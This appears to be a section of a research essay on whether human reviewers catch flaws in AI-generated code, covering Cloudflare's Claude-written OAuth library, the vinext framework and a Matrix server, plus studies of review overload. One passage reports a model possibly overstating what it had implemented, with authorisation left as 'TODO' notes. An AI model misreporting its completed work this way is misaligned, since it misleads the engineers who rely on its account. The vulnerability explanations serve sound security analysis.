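If reviewers do miss more flaws in generated code, it may simply be because the code is unfamiliar. A stranger's hand-written library might be just as hard to review. Several experiments come close to this question, but most vary what reviewers believe about the code while keeping the code the same.

Singh and colleagues told some of their 385 developers that a revision came from a person and others that it came from an AI, and found no statistically supported effect. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) likewise found that ratings depended on whether the author was supposedly a junior or a very senior engineer, not on whether they had disclosed using AI. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers read human code from before October 2021, with faults added and parts labelled as the work of a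 fictional AI tool. They spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinize it more closely.

Tang and colleagues used generated code in a study with 28 participants. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants couldn't reliably recognise generated code without help, but when told where it came from, they searched and verified more and repaired it better. Researchers could therefore run a fairer experiment by leaving the labels off, since many reviewers wouldn't know which code a model had written.

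Such an experiment would need three kinds of code: code from a project the reviewer knows, hand-written code from a stranger, and generated code. Suppose reviewers find 60 percent of the flaws in the familiar code and 30 percent in the generated code. If they also find 30 percent in the stranger's code, unfamiliarity explains the whole difference, but if they find 60 percent there, something about the generated code must be responsible. The flaws would have to be ones that people and models had actually made, because planting the same flaws in all three kinds of code would remove the difference that Spinellis describes. They would also have to be matched by type. Otherwise, reviewers might find a smaller share of the flaws in generated code only because more of those flaws were missing checks.

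Researchers could then rewrite the generated code in a clumsier style while keeping its flaws. If reviewers found more of the flaws, the polish had been hiding them. Eye tracking would also help test Agarwal and colleagues' two explanations. If polish is the problem, reviewers should read less closely, but if lost intent is the problem, they should miss flaws even when they read every line. A written statement of what the login library must refuse would address lost intent by giving reviewers something to compare the code with, but if polish is the problem, they might skim the statement too.

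## What was missed in generated components that skilled teams released?

Without an experiment like that, the best evidence about generated core components comes from ones that engineers have released. Cloudflare has presented three since early 2025: a login library, a web framework and a chat server. All three had security flaws at release, although people had checked them to very different degrees. By Cloudflare's account, experts read every line of the login library, while hardly anyone read the framework.

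### A login library with a missing check

The library, workers-oauth-provider, controls access to programs on Cloudflare's hosting platform, Workers. It implements OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application limited access to her account on another service without sharing her password. For example, if she wants a calendar app to read her work email, the app sends her browser to the email provider, where she logs in and approves the request. The provider then sends her browser back to the app with a short-lived code, which the app exchanges for an access token.

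The redirect address is where the provider sends the browser. Each app registers its allowed addresses in advance, and the provider must refuse all others. Otherwise an attacker could make a link that names the calendar app but contains the attacker's own address, and the code would go there. A further protection, PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), makes a stolen code useless by itself. The app generates a secret at the start of each login, sends the provider a scrambled version, and must send the original to get a token.

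Cloudflare disclosed in the library's README in March 2025 that Anthropic's model Claude had largely written the code. According to the README, security experts who already knew the OAuth standards checked every line against them. The main author, Kenton Varda, was sceptical at first and expected to laugh at terrible code, but was shocked by how good it was.

Within about two months, Cloudflare had disclosed two vulnerabilities in the library. In one of them, CVE-2025-4143, the library checked the redirect address when an app exchanged its code for a token, but not earlier, when the user approved the request, according to *CVE-2025-4143 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The earlier check matters much more because the browser has already delivered the code by the time of the exchange.

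For an attack to work, the application built on the library also had to approve returning apps without asking the user again, as many applications do, and the user had to visit a malicious website. Cloudflare rated the flaw medium severity, at 6.0 out of 10.

The other flaw, CVE-2025-4144, let an attacker make the library skip the PKCE check it implemented, according to OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025). OpenCVE's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) describes the protection as completely bypassed and gives the flaw a score of 5.3.

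In the NVD entry, the library's author admits that he "knew what he was doing but flubbed it". He was well aware that the redirect address had to be checked and thought about the requirement a lot while designing the library, but then forgot to make sure the check was in the code.

In the earlier formula, *d* = *a* × *k*, his *k* for this flaw was close to 100 percent. He would have recognised the missing check if he had looked for it, so the failure was in *a*. Thinking about the check so much may even have made it feel finished, as when the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator "remembered" cues that had never appeared. This is a guess about his memory, but it fits his account better than a lack of knowledge does.

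The statement that experts reviewed every line could also be true, because a missing check isn't on any line. Comparing the code with the standard should have exposed the gap, but only if the reviewers took each rule in the standard and looked for the code that enforces it. A reviewer who instead takes each line of code and looks up the matching rule won't notice a rule that the code leaves out. Cloudflare didn't say which way its reviewers worked.

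### What the author caught

Cloudflare published the prompts along with the code, so outsiders can see some of the mistakes that Varda did catch. The library encrypts some information about each user so that only someone with a valid token can read it. But Claude had stored a "backup" of the encryption key in the same record as the encrypted information, so anyone who got hold of the stored records could have read the information without a token. Varda asked whether this defeated the encryption, then had Claude remove the backup.

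He also caught a subtler version of the same problem. Claude had encrypted the encryption key using a hash of the token, a scrambled value that nobody can turn back into the token. But the library already used that hash as the token's ID and stored it next to the encrypted key, so a thief who copied the records could have decrypted the key. Few generalists would have noticed this, and he must have been reading at least that part of the code closely.

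Both of these mistakes were visible in code that Claude had written, whereas the redirect flaw was something missing from the code. But the experts also missed two visible errors, the PKCE flaw and one that an outside reader found.

That reader was Neil Madden, who wrote a book on API security and spent years in the OAuth working group. He looked briefly at the library during some meetings and found that it generated token IDs in which some characters came up slightly more often than others. Programmers commonly make this mistake by taking a random number from 0 to 255, dividing it by 62 and using the remainder to pick one of the 62 letters and digits. Since 256 isn't a multiple of 62, the first eight characters each come up five times in 256 and the rest only four times.

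Madden didn't think anyone could exploit the bias, but he took it as a sign that experts either hadn't read every line or had trusted the model too much. He suspected the former, because Varda had added 21 sets of changes directly to the main copy of the code on the first day, with no sign of any review. The public history doesn't show whether Madden was right, because Varda could have read each change before adding it, and colleagues could have read the finished library later, without leaving a trace.

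The date of the biased code matters more for complacency. As far as Madden could tell, the code arrived in the first set of changes, when Varda still expected the model to fail, so a long run of good work can't have made him less careful by then. The model's good work after that might explain why nobody went back and found the error.

Madden also criticised the tests, which covered only basic functions. He expected at least one test for everything that the standard requires or forbids, which would have included trying an unregistered redirect address. He faulted the library for letting almost any website read its responses, but its history showed that people, not the model, had decided on this.

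Another of Madden's examples looks more like a commission error. The engineers wanted to support apps that can't keep a secret, such as those that run entirely in a browser, and Claude suggested a method that the newest version of OAuth has dropped. He inferred from their message that they hadn't known what was needed and had followed the suggestion. But they hadn't followed it blindly, since they describe the method as discouraged in the README and left it off by default.

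Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* also finds fundamental design flaws in the library, though it counts Cloudflare's security experts among the top 1 percent in the industry. Ory sells identity software, so it benefits if companies decide against generating their own. But it raises a problem that could affect even excellent reviewers, who may build up a detailed understanding of generated code only for the next prompt to change much of it.

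### Was the author complacent?

The login library is weak evidence of complacency. Varda wanted to find faults, knew the subject and found some difficult ones. He may have had limited attention to give, though. In a reply to the Hacker News user srhtftw, he wrote that he had done most of the work on about five days spread over a month, when he also had plenty of other duties as lead engineer of Workers. Complacency and ordinary slips both tend to appear under those conditions.

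It is also unclear whether writing the approval step by hand would have reminded Varda of the redirect check. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), he estimated that the library took a few days with AI and would have taken a few weeks, perhaps months, by hand. Madden once worked on a hand-written OAuth product that had hundreds of security bugs despite expert reviews and a very large set of automated tests. He thought Cloudflare's library was probably no worse than what a person would have written, though he knew engineers who would have done better.

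It is also unknown how hard the two disclosed flaws were to find. MITRE's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025), the official record of the PKCE flaw, lists how it was discovered as "UNKNOWN". Cloudflare's review would look careless if an outsider found the flaw in ten minutes, but reasonable if a specialist needed a week.

Teams that use the library have even less reason to look for such flaws. Cloudflare advertises that a program using it receives the details of an already authenticated user, with "No need to perform any checks of your own." The payroll team in the earlier example relied on its library in the same way. The library's page on npm, a site that distributes JavaScript packages, shows 58,763 downloads in a week. Automated systems account for many downloads on such sites, so the number of teams using the library is much smaller.

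### A framework that almost nobody read

In February 2026 Cloudflare released vinext, a reimplementation of the popular web framework Next.js. Such a framework routes requests, caches pages and runs the code that restricts access to private pages, so it contains several core components.

In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager, describes planning the architecture with Claude for a couple of hours and then giving it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and the tests. If the tests passed, the change was merged, and if they failed, Claude tried again. AI agents reviewed the pull requests, and other agents dealt with their comments. The work took under a week and more than 800 sessions, and the model use cost about $1,100.

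According to the README of Cloudflare's *vinext*, "mostly nobody" was reviewing the code. Faulkner wrote that every line had passed the quality gates people expect for human-written code, but the gates he listed were all automatic. The project had more than 1,700 tests, plus 380 that ran in a real browser, and he took some of them directly from Next.js.

Security researchers soon found flaws that the tests had missed. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reported seven vulnerabilities in vinext, and its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced them on X. The security company Hacktron ran its own AI system on vinext overnight and got 45 findings. Pedhapati and Jaiswal report in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext* that 24 remained after they dropped false positives and some minor issues and checked the rest by hand.

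| Severity | Vercel | Hacktron |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 4 |
| High | 2 | 7 |
| Medium | 2 | 8 |
| Low | 1 | 3 |
| Informational | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 24 |

Vercel and Hacktron found a few of the same bugs, so adding the two totals would overcount them. Pedhapati and Jaiswal note that many of the 24 share a cause, and all four critical ones involve mixing up data from different requests. They also warn that their AI system often gets severity wrong, though they stand by the critical ratings.

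### How one user gets another's session

While a web server waits for the database to return data for Alice's request, it starts working on Bob's. The framework therefore has to keep each visitor's details separate, including the session cookie that identifies who is logged in.

Node, the system that runs JavaScript on servers, has a tool for this that can be used in two ways. It can create a separate compartment for each request, or it can attach the details to whatever is running at that moment. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, the model used the second method because it was simpler and all the tests passed. But Cloudflare Workers doesn't offer that method, so the code fell back on a single store that every request shared.

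The mix-up then happens in four steps:

1. Alice's request writes her session into the shared store and pauses to wait for the database.
2. Bob's request arrives and writes his session over hers.
3. The database answers, and the server goes back to Alice's request.
4. Alice's request reads the store, finds Bob's session and builds her page with his data.

The tests sent one request at a time, so step 2 never happened, and ten thousand more tests of that kind would not have helped. A developer trying out a new site alone would also be unlikely to see the problem. Suppose every request pauses for a tenth of a second, while others reach the same copy of the program at random, at an average of *r* per second. The chance that another request arrives during the pause is

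1 − e^(−0.1*r*).

At one request a minute, the chance is about one in 600. At ten requests a second, it is 63 percent. The flaw would therefore rarely appear in a demonstration but would occur routinely on a busy site. Faulkner had warned that vinext had not yet handled meaningful traffic at scale.

An engineer reading the code who knew both the Node tool and the limits of Workers might well have questioned the shared store, since Cloudflare built Workers and vinext was meant to run there first. But she would have had to connect the model's choice, the missing feature and the fallback. Nobody seems to have been given that chance, so the case can't show how likely an engineer was to catch the problem.

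### An address decoded twice

Another flaw let a visitor reach a private page without logging in. Web addresses can contain characters written as numeric codes, which the server decodes into ordinary characters. Someone can also encode the codes themselves, so that the server has to decode the address twice to recover the original text.

Sites built with Next.js often use middleware, code that runs before a page loads, to check for a login. A typical rule is that if the address begins with "/admin", the visitor must be logged in. Next.js decodes the address once and uses the same result throughout. In vinext, two different parts of the program each decoded it, and the middleware ran between them:

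| Stage | Layers of encoding left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | 2 | The server accepts it |
| First decoding | 1 | The address still doesn't read "/admin" |
| Login check | 1 | The rule doesn't match, so nobody has to log in |
| Second decoding | 0 | The address now reads "/admin" |
| Page lookup | 0 | The server sends the private page |

Pedhapati and Jaiswal stress that the code at each layer was correct, so this is another case of correct parts failing together. To find the flaw, a reviewer would have had to follow one address through the whole program and check its form at each stage.

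A test with a single request could have caught this flaw, but somebody would have had to think of encoding the address twice.

### Rules that were never written down

The large test suite did not ensure that vinext kept all of Next.js's safe behavior. Pedhapati and Jaiswal describe a flaw in which vinext cached each response by the request's address, method and content, but ignored the part of the request that identified the user. If two people asked the same internal service for "my profile", the second could receive the first one's data.

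Next.js avoids this with a rule that keeps such requests out of the shared cache. Reportedly, the rule came from problems on live websites and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests, so a model working from only those two sources could not have learned it. An experienced engineer might have learned it by once shipping the same bug.

Cloudflare had decided in advance that vinext would not support edge cases that depend on undocumented behaviour, and said so in the README. That is sensible when the behaviour is a quirk, but the caching rule was a protection, and it was undocumented too. Nobody could tell the quirks from the protections without knowing what the undocumented behaviours were.

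A program that doesn't copy the original's code may also avoid its mistakes. When researchers disclosed a group of React and Next.js vulnerabilities in May 2026, the latest vinext release was not affected by any of them, according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026).

### An experiment that people used

People checked vinext less than they checked the login library. Whether that was complacency depends on what vinext was for. Faulkner reports that the model confidently got things wrong and that he regularly had to correct its course, so a perfect record hadn't made him complacent. He and Cloudflare were also open about the lack of human review. Reading all the code would have defeated the purpose of an experiment in how far AI could get, and a flaw in a demonstration causes little loss (*L* in the earlier formula).

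But *L* didn't stay small. Faulkner's opening paragraph calls vinext a drop-in replacement for Next.js and mentions customers already running it in production. One was CIO.gov, a US government site then in beta. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes the warning that vinext was experimental as buried midway through the announcement, though the README had a prominent warning at the top.

If anyone was complacent, it may have been the people who put vinext on a live site, but there is no record of what they checked. They might have read the relevant code, or decided the risk was low because their site had only public pages, where a login bypass does no harm. Neither Rauch's statement nor Hacktron's account mentions an attack on a real site.

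Cloudflare later treated vinext as a serious product. The first beta came about 20 weeks after the announcement, according to *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*. While vinext was still in beta, Cloudflare recommended it as the default way to run Next.js applications on Workers. Version 1.0 came out in September 2026, and Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) calls it production-ready. About seven months of further work therefore followed the week that produced most of the features. The early flaws are a fair measure of that first week, but they don't show how safe the later versions are.

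### A chat server without permissions

The third component was even less finished. *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver*, an article by Nick Kuntz published on Cloudflare's blog in January 2026, described a server for Matrix, an open standard for encrypted chat. Separate organisations run Matrix servers that exchange messages, so each server has to check who may do what in a shared room.

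Kuntz wrote that he had carried over the core logic, including authorisation. The Matrix Foundation (2026), which maintains the standard, replied that the code checked no permissions and compared it to a file system that ignores permissions. According to InfoQ (2026), the code contained notes such as "TODO: Check authorization" in critical places. The Stack reports that the README at first called the server "production-grade". Cloudflare then updated the article to describe the server as a proof of concept and a personal project.

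The Foundation suggested, sympathetically, that someone using a model to implement an unfamiliar protocol might not know where the model had overstated what it had done. That would be a shortage of *k*, the ability to recognise a flaw. But a developer doesn't need to understand Matrix to see that a note reading "check authorization" marks unfinished work, and a text search for "TODO" would have found every such note.

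Kuntz may have seen the notes and thought them acceptable in a demo. If so, the code was a reasonable prototype, and the mistake was in how it was described. The article shows signs of hasty checking, since it gives two different programs as the one he started from. Either way, the missing checks were far easier to spot than Varda's missing redirect check, and counting both as expert reviewers failing to find a vulnerability would be misleading.

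### Rivals and hand-written flaws

The people who publicised vinext's flaws had something to gain. Vercel competes with Cloudflare to host websites, and BestHub's *Vercel Uncovers 7 Vulnerabilities in Cloudflare’s New Framework* reports that Vercel released a guide to moving from Cloudflare when it publicised the flaws. The roles were reversed in March 2025. After a flaw in Next.js let attackers get past login checks, Cloudflare released a tool for moving away from Vercel and Rauch complained of "childish tactics", according to TBPN Digest (2025).

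Hacktron sells security testing, and Pedhapati and Jaiswal argue that companies releasing AI-written code will need a lot of it. These interests explain why vinext got so much attention so quickly, but they are a poor reason to doubt that the flaws existed, because two companies found some of them independently and Cloudflare fixed the ones Hacktron had reported.

The bigger difficulty is that Next.js has had similar flaws, and worse ones. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) describes a vulnerability in React, which Next.js is built on, that let attackers run their own code on a server. It received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Other Next.js flaws closely resemble the two in vinext. Cloudflare's *Changelog* covers a 2026 vulnerability that let visitors bypass login checks in middleware. In October 2026, vuln.today listed one that could put the wrong content in a shared cache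 and serve it to other users.

OpenNext, an older tool for running Next.js sites on other companies' servers, has had nearly the same address problem. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Opennextjs/Cloudflare package* describes a flaw in which the login check and the cache interpret an encoded address differently, so a visitor can receive a protected page from the cache. The feature responsible is off by default. Developers can evidently make such mistakes without an AI model, though by 2026 nobody outside these projects can be sure how much of their newer code people wrote by hand.

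Counting published flaws wouldn't show which kind of code is safer either. According to stack.watch, Vercel's products had 9 published vulnerabilities in 2025 and 55 in 2026 by mid-November. It seems more likely that people searched much harder, with AI's help, than that the code became six times worse in a year.

### What would make the comparison fair?

Pedhapati and Jaiswal concede that first versions written by people are just as fragile, and that in their audits version 1 is almost always the easy target. Over about ten years, users and attackers have exposed many of the mistakes in Next.js. A week-old vinext should be compared with a week-old hand-written framework that has the same features, but nobody can write one in a week. Researchers would have to choose between matching the time spent and matching the amount of work.

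They would also need to search both programs equally hard. Two teams could audit each one separately, without knowing how it was written, and then compare their lists. The overlap gives an estimate of how many flaws both teams missed, much as ecologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

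*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Vercel found 7 flaws in vinext and Hacktron found 24. Pedhapati and Jaiswal write only that "a few" were the same. If that means three, the estimated total is 56 flaws, and if it means five, it is about 34. These figures are rough. Hacktron counted several symptoms of one cause separately, and both companies probably found the easiest flaws, which would make the estimate too low. But with the same calculation for a hand-written framework, we could compare the two frameworks by the estimated flaws in their code instead of by the flaws that somebody published.

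The choice of components can also bias the results. Vinext attracted attention from rivals and researchers because an AI had written it, and a generated library that works well doesn't make the news. A fair sample would therefore include every generated component that a group of companies released in a given period, whether or not anyone complained about it.

Even that would only show which code had more flaws. To learn whether reduced checking let them through, a company would have to record which files its engineers read and for how long. Researchers could then compare the read and unread files of the same component. Engineers tend to read the files that worry them most, so the unread ones might have fewer flaws because their code handles simpler tasks. Choosing which files to review at random would solve this. For a framework like vinext, which had almost no human review, this would also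 take less reading than reviewing every file.

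## What happens to review when the volume of code rises?

Many companies expect an engineer to read generated code before it ships, though Cloudflare never planned for people to read all of vinext. Models now produce code faster than engineers can read it. An engineer who approves her fortieth change of the day after a glance may have run out of time, even if she looks complacent.

Developers often use the term "review fatigue" for three different problems. An engineer who has been reading code for three hours gets tired and notices less than she did at the start. One who has an hour to approve ten changes has six minutes for each, however alert she is. Another may have plenty of time and energy but no longer care whether she does the job well.

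These problems affect different parts of the earlier rule, under which an hour of reading is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. Tiredness lowers *d*, the chance of finding a flaw in that hour. A shortage of time raises *c*, because an hour spent on the login library leaves less time for other changes, and *c* includes the value of whatever she would have found in those. Loss of motivation doesn't change any of the company's figures, but it makes the hour feel more burdensome to the person doing the reading.

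### What the Cisco study measured

Much of the usual advice about the pace of review goes back to a study that SmartBear, a maker of code review software, finished at Cisco in May 2006. For ten months, 50 developers of a teleconferencing product reviewed every change before it entered the shared code. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's own summary on AgileConnection, covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code.

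SmartBear used the study's data to set two limits that people still quote. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change was longer than 200 lines, and SmartBear set the maximum at 400. Reviewers also found fewer defects when they read too fast. SmartBear put the limit at 400 to 500 lines an hour and concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 probably wasn't looking at the code at all.

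The advice to stop after an hour has a weaker basis. The summary derives it from the other two limits, which are to review no more than 400 lines at once and to read no faster than 400 lines an hour. It doesn't follow from them, because someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour obeys both limits and takes two hours. The summary adds that performance generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated effort, which may well be true, but AgileConnection shows no measurements of it.

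The summary doesn't include another popular figure, that a review within these limits finds 70 to 90 percent of the defects. To calculate that figure, SmartBear would have needed to know how many defects the reviewers missed.

The study also defined "defect" broadly. According to an account of the full study on mikeconley.ca, it meant any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name could count as much as a missing login check. SmartBear didn't fully trust the developers' defect logs and recounted the defects in a random sample of 300 reviews. Longer changes may also contain more routine code, with fewer defects to find per thousand lines.

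The Cisco study is reasonable evidence that people find fewer defects when they rush, but it is poor evidence about tiredness and no evidence about generated code. Its most useful figure here may be the typical rate of about 15 defects found per hour. If that rate doesn't change with reading speed, a reviewer who covers twice as much code in an hour finds the same number of defects in code that contains twice as many.

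### A queue that doubles

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews.

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a week to review 40 changes averaging 80 lines each. She has to read 400 lines an hour, which is about as fast as SmartBear recommends. If her colleagues start using agents and send her 80 changes a week, she has to read 800 lines an hour. If the changes also become 75% longer, she has to read 1,400 lines an hour, and SmartBear would assume that she wasn't looking at the code.

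If the reviewer can't get more hours, she can read faster, let changes wait, or approve some of them unread. To compare these options, suppose one change in ten contains a flaw, and she finds half of the remaining flaws with every twelve minutes she spends reading a change. In six minutes, she would find 29 percent of the flaws.

| | Minutes per change | Flaws found per week | Flaws released per week | Changes waiting after ten weeks |
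|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the queue doubled | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Read faster | 6 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Let changes wait | 12 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| Approve half unread | 12 or 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Reading every change quickly finds slightly more flaws than reading half of them properly and approving the rest unread, because reviewers find the most in their first few minutes on each change. This holds only if a quick read can find any flaw, just less often. If it takes ten minutes to understand how the login library handles tokens, a reviewer who stops after six will not notice the missing check. She would do better to read half the changes properly, and better still to choose which half, so that she reads the library and skips the report script.

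Making changes wait for review keeps the standard of review up, but it can't go on for long. The queue grows by 40 changes a week, so after ten weeks a new change would wait another ten weeks for review. Somebody will ask the reviewer to hurry well before then.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

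The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025, and by then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

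That load includes pull requests that no person reviewed. The share with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If the number of reviewers per pull request stayed the same, each person reviewed about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before.

The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra pull requests went:

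| | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests with reviewer comments grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra pull requests were either approved without comment or got no human review, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold. This is what one would expect if people had a fixed capacity for careful reviewing and the company had already used it up.

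A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer has already dealt with the small mistakes. The records show only who commented, so they can't be used to tell whether a silent reviewer read the code.

Changes also took longer to merge at first. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold fell in early 2026. Among pull requests with a human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Careful human review did not get faster. The company recovered its speed by approving a larger share of changes with little or no human reading.

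Another result counts against the idea that reviewers simply trusted AI too much. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-labelled ones got about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging. They were no less likely to get a human review. If trust in AI had caused the decline in commenting, AI-labelled code should have received fewer comments than the rest. The comparison doesn't rule out that explanation, though, because the company decided which pull requests got the label, and these may have been harder to review for reasons other than size.

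### Did quality fall?

In two measures of how often developers had to undo or repair their work, He and colleagues found no sign that thinner review had let many more bugs through. Reverts, which are pull requests that reverse an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. Within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were busier in general and not with fixes in particular. The results after two weeks were similar.

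This is substantial evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests with a human comment had fallen by almost half. If those comments had been preventing many serious bugs, at least some of the bugs should have led to reverts. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught them, the models made fewer mistakes than people had, or many of the missing comments would have been about style. A manager at the company could reasonably conclude that much of the skipped reading hadn't been worth an engineer's time.

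By contrast, the researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The company's records don't show whether these fixes repaired new or old code. AI tools also tend to write more consistent pull request titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise.

Neither measure would reveal much about vulnerabilities. Developers revert a change when they notice a problem, but the login library with the missing check works for every employee who signs in. Cloudflare took roughly two months to disclose the flaws in its login library, and a repair made that late would fall outside the two-week window. Vulnerabilities could also become much more common without changing the totals much. If they rose from one pull request in 5,000 to one in 1,000, and developers promptly reverted every one, the share of reverts would rise by less than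 a tenth of a percentage point.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on spending and many new repositories. The results therefore support the narrow conclusion that a company can halve the share of changes that people comment on without seeing an obvious rise in reverts over the following months.

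### Hurried, tired or fed up?

Company records can't show why a reviewer said nothing. Newman and colleagues asked developers directly, in a survey in July and August 2026 and in interviews with 24 people, most of whom had unusually heavy review loads. Survey respondents who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived compared their experience then and now:

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Yes | No, the opposite |
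|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| They more often review less thoroughly than they want to | 47% | 19% |
| They more often feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewing is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| They have less patience and focus for it | 53% | 19% |

The first three rows describe a shortage of time. People who say they review less thoroughly than they want to still want to be thorough, so these answers don't suggest a lack of motivation. They don't suggest complacency either, since a complacent reviewer would probably think she had read enough. Being drained could mean tiredness at the end of a session or a growing dislike of the work, and the survey doesn't separate the two.

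About 9 percent of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also reported an improvement, with more saying that descriptions lacking necessary context had become rarer (47 percent) than more common (20 percent).

The developers interviewed gave several reasons for the pressure. One said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned an expectation to merge three pull requests a week, which would reward writing code over reading it. A third used to read a change less rigorously if its author usually wrote code that worked. Now he can't tell how much of a change the author wrote, so he feels he has to read everything as if it came from an intern. Each change therefore takes him longer to review, and there are more changes to review.

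Reviewers have also lost motivation because reviewing a colleague's code is no longer as much a way to teach them. In one survey question, 62 percent of respondents said their exchanges with authors now felt less like mentoring, while 19 percent disagreed. If the code's author pastes each comment into an agent and sends back the result, the reviewer is correcting a model that may make the same mistake next month. One interviewee said he "no longer had patience" to read code line by line, a problem that more hours wouldn't necessarily solve.

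Agarwal and colleagues separate these causes in the theory they built from practitioners' writing. In their account, a heavy load makes reviews shallower directly, by leaving less time for each change, and indirectly, by reducing reviewers' motivation to do the job well. Teams that respond by having engineers spend more of the week reviewing can lower motivation further, since many engineers prefer to write code. The theory also links polished code to shallow reviews, regardless of load. If this is right, reviewers might still skim even if a company halved their queue. Nobody has yet tested these links against each other.

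### Who pays for the extra work?

Reviewers can also push some of the work back to the author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports on 239 practitioners, apparently from the same survey as *Plausible Is Not Enough*. About 78 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Two-thirds wanted the automated tests to pass before they started a review, and 57 percent wanted a clear description of the purpose. Sixty-five percent were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request if its description was vague, and 51 percent if it was very large and not divided into clear parts.

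In the queue example, the reviewer lets some changes wait, choosing them by how much work the author has left for her. An author who explains what the login library must refuse spends perhaps twenty minutes and may save every reviewer an hour. But an author can easily meet the conditions by using a model, which can write a clear description and passing tests for code that nobody has read.

Respondents said they were less likely to accept code without further explanation if an AI had written it. For a change described as reorganising code without altering its behaviour, 52 percent were likely to do so if a person had written it, and 20 percent if an AI had. For authentication and other security-sensitive code, the figures were 8 and 5 percent. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits. The gaps did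 not vary detectably with experience in code review.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the silent approvals in the company records, though the two describe different people. Perhaps reviewers do apply these standards to authentication code but approve other changes without comment. They may also endorse standards in a survey that they don't follow at the end of the day, when thirty changes are waiting.

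A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that developers often approve generated code without fully understanding it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if people think human review can't keep up. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45 percent of the 377 respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Eighty-two percent said that developers still manually reviewed most or all generated code before merging it. But 58 percent said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11 percent mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. A company could truthfully report that people review nearly all of its generated code, even if they understand much of it only in outline.

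### Overload and complacency

A reviewer is overloaded when she has less time than she needs to review the code, even if she divides that time as well as possible. A complacent reviewer could check more closely but doesn't, because the AI's good record makes checking seem unnecessary. In the earlier formula, overload raises *c*, while complacency makes *p*, the chance of a serious flaw, seem smaller than it is.

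Suppose twenty systems depend on the login library and the first hour of reading it is worth $500. An engineer's hour costs $200, so she should normally spend it. But if she has only one hour left this week, and an hour on the encryption code in the same queue is worth $900, she is right to read the encryption code. The library then goes out unread because she lacks time, even though she has misjudged nothing. A complacent engineer has time to read the library but spends it on the payments bug because the model's last thirty-nine changes were fine.

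A quick approval with no comments can have several causes, which makes field studies of review hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers of agent-written code approved more and commented less over time. Growing trust could explain that, but so could a growing queue or better code.

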